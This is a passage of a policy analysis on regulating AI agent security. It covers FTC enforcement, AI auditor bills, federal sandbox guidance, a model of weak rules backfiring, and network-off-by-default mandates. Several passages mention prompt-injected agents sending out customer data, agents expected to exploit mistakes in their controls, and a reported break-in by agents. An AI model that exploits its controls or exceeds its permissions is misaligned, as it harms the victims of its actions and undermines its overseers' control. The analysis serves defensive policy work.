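The oldest of these laws may apply most directly to an agent's controls. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to the one economists use to decide whether a control is worthwhile, and it can apply to any part of the product.

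The FTC has already used this power against an insecure default. In 2016 it settled with ASUS, whose home routers let people reach their stored files over the internet. One feature's default setting let anyone on the internet access those files. ASUS had to set up a security program and accept independent audits for 20 years. An agent platform that left stored logins open to any injected instruction might face a similar complaint, especially if its maker had advertised it as secure.

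The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, so much of the pressure comes from the order that follows and the penalties for breaking it. The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to have reasonable security without defining what that meant.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law or give other platforms a rule to follow.

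### Who audits the auditors

An audit can make a company's security claims believable if the auditor is competent and doesn't depend on pleasing the client. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced the same year, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits.

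The register addresses auditors' honesty but doesn't specify what they should test. SB 813 offered developers a much stronger reason to take part but weakened liability. If a lenient certifier and a strict one offered the same legal protection, developers would prefer the lenient one, much as untrustworthy websites were drawn to privacy seals. The state would have to watch the certifiers closely to prevent this.

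Neither approach automatically covers an agent's sandbox. An auditor who reviews a developer's policies may never check whether a tricked agent can contact an unknown server. The audit would have to cover the finished product, including its connectors, in the configuration customers use.

### Three voluntary efforts

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models. It contains ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies ask companies to give each agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections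 to a strict allowlist, send its traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

This advice on permissions and isolation is good and would have been useful before the Hugging Face break-in. It is mainly for companies that are still training or testing their agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. A company could therefore follow the incident plan and still be unprepared for the attack that customers are most likely to face.

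Nobody checks whether companies follow the guide. The agencies recommend working with independent auditors, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risks before work starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also ask companies to share control incidents and near-misses with the government. The guide doesn't require companies to disclose near-misses, though a separate reporting law may.

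Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guide leaves victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in the gap he describes. Under the guide, companies should coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents. But the guide can't give a victim like Hugging Face a right to the agents' records, which Delangue had to ask OpenAI for.

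The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 is more relevant to products on sale. It covers sandboxes, network limits, approval of risky actions and provenance tracking, and recommends sandbox testing for tools from outside a vetted directory before they touch real data. It also acknowledges that some approval prompts may create only an "illusion of oversight". But the Forum calls the brief a preliminary overview, and much of it describes what "some developers" do, so it offers other developers useful ideas but no definite requirements that an inspector could check.

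President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An outside auditor is an improvement on self-assessment, but the accord is voluntary, and these measures concern how a company governs itself, not the default settings of its agents.

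### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a modest legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe when it applies to only one of the firms involved.

In the simplest version of their model, a provider trains a general-purpose model and a second firm adapts it for customers. Here the second firm is an agent platform. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue. The provider then raises safety from zero to β₀, and the platform raises it further to β₁. Their payoffs are:

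Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Platform: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The provider's share of revenue is δ, and r is how much revenue each unit of safety brings in. The costs c₀ and c₁ are multiplied by squares, so each further improvement costs a firm more than the last. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Legal minimum | Safety from the provider | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Platform's payoff |
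|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the platform only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the provider only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the platform | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider does some of the safety work because the platform wouldn't make up for its absence. If the provider did nothing, the platform would stop at 0.25 and the product would earn half as much. Once the law requires the platform to reach 0.40, the provider can stop investing and leave all the work to the platform. The platform complies because it still makes a small profit, and customers get a less safe product than they had before the law.

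In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.50 can't lower safety, because the firms would have chosen 0.50 without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some minimum just below the unregulated level always lowers safety if both firms get part of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where firms choose performance as well as safety.

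The right regulation makes both firms better off by legally binding them to invest more. Each would gain if both did so, but without the law neither can trust the other to follow through after they have agreed on the split. This could be one reason some companies ask for regulation, although a company may also ask for rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

### What the backfire depends on

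The model assumes that safer products earn more. If customers paid only a tenth as much for safety (r = 0.1), the firms would choose a safety level of 0.05 without a rule. The harmful range would shrink to between 0.0375 and 0.05, and a minimum of 0.10 would double safety. Above 0.20, neither firm could make a profit. So a weak rule can do little damage to safety where customers can't see security and hardly pay for it, which is where regulation is most needed.

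The result also depends on the model developer and the agent seller being separate firms. A company that did both, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, would keep all the revenue and have nobody to pass the work to. With the same numbers, it would choose a level of 1.00 without any law. The danger is greater for the many platforms that build on another company's model.

Timing also matters because the provider invests after the revenue split is fixed, knowing that the platform will then have to make up any shortfall. Tsoy, whose model treats bargaining and safety costs differently, finds that a minimum never reduces the provider's investment.

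Finally, Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that either firm can raise, but a provider's training against prompt injection and a platform's sandbox aren't interchangeable. A law that required better sandboxes might still tempt a provider to train its model less against injection, since each successful attack would do less damage. But the provider couldn't leave that training to the platform as easily as Laufer and colleagues assume, because most platforms can't retrain a model they rent. Their result is a good reason to check how a rule affects the firm it doesn't cover, but it does little to justify avoiding minimum standards altogether.

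### What earlier security rules achieved

Breach-notification laws, which make companies tell people when someone has stolen their data, are among the best-studied security rules. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when American states adopted these laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

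That is a modest effect for a fairly cheap rule. Companies may be taking more care, people may be protecting themselves after a warning, or both. With agents, a warning leaves less room for self-protection. Someone who learns of a stolen card number can cancel the card, but a firm that learns of a fraudulent payment may be too late to get the money back.

Rules for connected devices are a closer match because they apply to the product itself. Since April 2024, Britain has banned manufacturers from giving consumer devices a common default password that is easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report vulnerabilities and state how long they will supply security updates. Annual surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of device makers with a public policy for vulnerability reports rose from about 10 percent in 2018 to about 27 percent in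 2022.

All of that rise came before the duty took effect. Some firms may have been preparing for the law, but voluntary standards and pressure from researchers could also explain it. Even after four years, nearly three quarters of the companies had no policy, which suggests that voluntary progress was slow. The surveys checked whether a company had published a policy and did not measure whether attackers broke into fewer of its devices.

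Security measures can cause harm. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), in *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality*, studied American hospitals that had suffered a breach, after which regulators often require better security. In the following years, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspect that new security steps, such as stricter logins, slowed staff down. Other changes after a breach could have contributed, but the study is a reason to judge a control by its side effects as well as by the attacks it stops.

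### Network access off by default

Suppose a law required every agent product to start with network access off and to connect only to servers the user had allowed. An invoice assistant that needs the mail server, the shared drive and the bank couldn't do anything until the bookkeeper allowed all three.

A careful seller would build a set-up screen that names the three servers and explains what each is for. The bookkeeper would spend a few minutes on it, and a hijacked assistant could then not send the customer list to an unknown website. A seller in a hurry would add an "Allow all" button, which would technically comply with the law. Many users would click it, as Claude Code's users did with "don't ask again". The rule would need to forbid a single switch that allows every connection, or at least require the platform to offer the narrow choice first.

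The law would make careful sellers less likely to lose customers to rivals. Suppose that without it, a careful seller loses 5 percent of its new customers because they give up at the set-up screen and go to a rival that doesn't have one. If every seller has to show the screen, most of those customers have no easier product to switch to, and the seller loses only the few who decide to pay their bills by hand. This is the best argument for a mandate, and it applies to any control that hurts a seller mainly by driving customers to a less careful rival.

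The control only partly protects this product, because an attacker could still misuse the mail server and bank connection that the assistant needs. Requiring a check against the supplier register before payments to new accounts would prevent more harm here. But a regulator writing one rule for coding agents, shopping agents and invoice assistants can't choose the best control for each. It could require a short list of general defaults and add specific rules for dangerous actions such as payments, as financial regulators already do for people.

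Compliance with a rule limiting agents to listed servers would be easier to measure than compliance with most controls. An inspector could install the product, have the agent try to contact an unlisted server, and see whether it connected. The test would have to include connectors and file tools as well as shell commands, since Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only some of these. A rule requiring agents to track where data came from would be much harder to inspect, because a value can lose its label at any step between, for example, the email it arrived in and the payment it is used for.

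Enforcement is more doubtful. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that national authorities will enforce the Cyber Resilience Act and that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If compliance costs a platform €30,000 a year and an authority inspects one product in 50 each year, a platform that cares only about money would comply if it expected a fine of at least €1.5 million. Authorities may hesitate to fine a small company that much, but they can also order an unsafe product off the market, which could be a stronger threat.

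Rules can also protect large firms from small ones. A compliance process that costs €100,000 works out to €100 per customer for a platform with 1,000 customers, but 10 cents for one with a million. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have handled data carelessly, so part of the loss could be an intended effect of the law, but it is hard to believe that all of it was.

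The Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption for small companies, which makes sense for security because a startup's agent can empty a bank account as easily as a large company's can. Making compliance cheap is a fairer way to help small platforms than exempting them. A simple network default costs little to build, and a public test that any developer could run would cost small firms almost nothing. Requiring long risk reports would favor companies that already employ people to write them.
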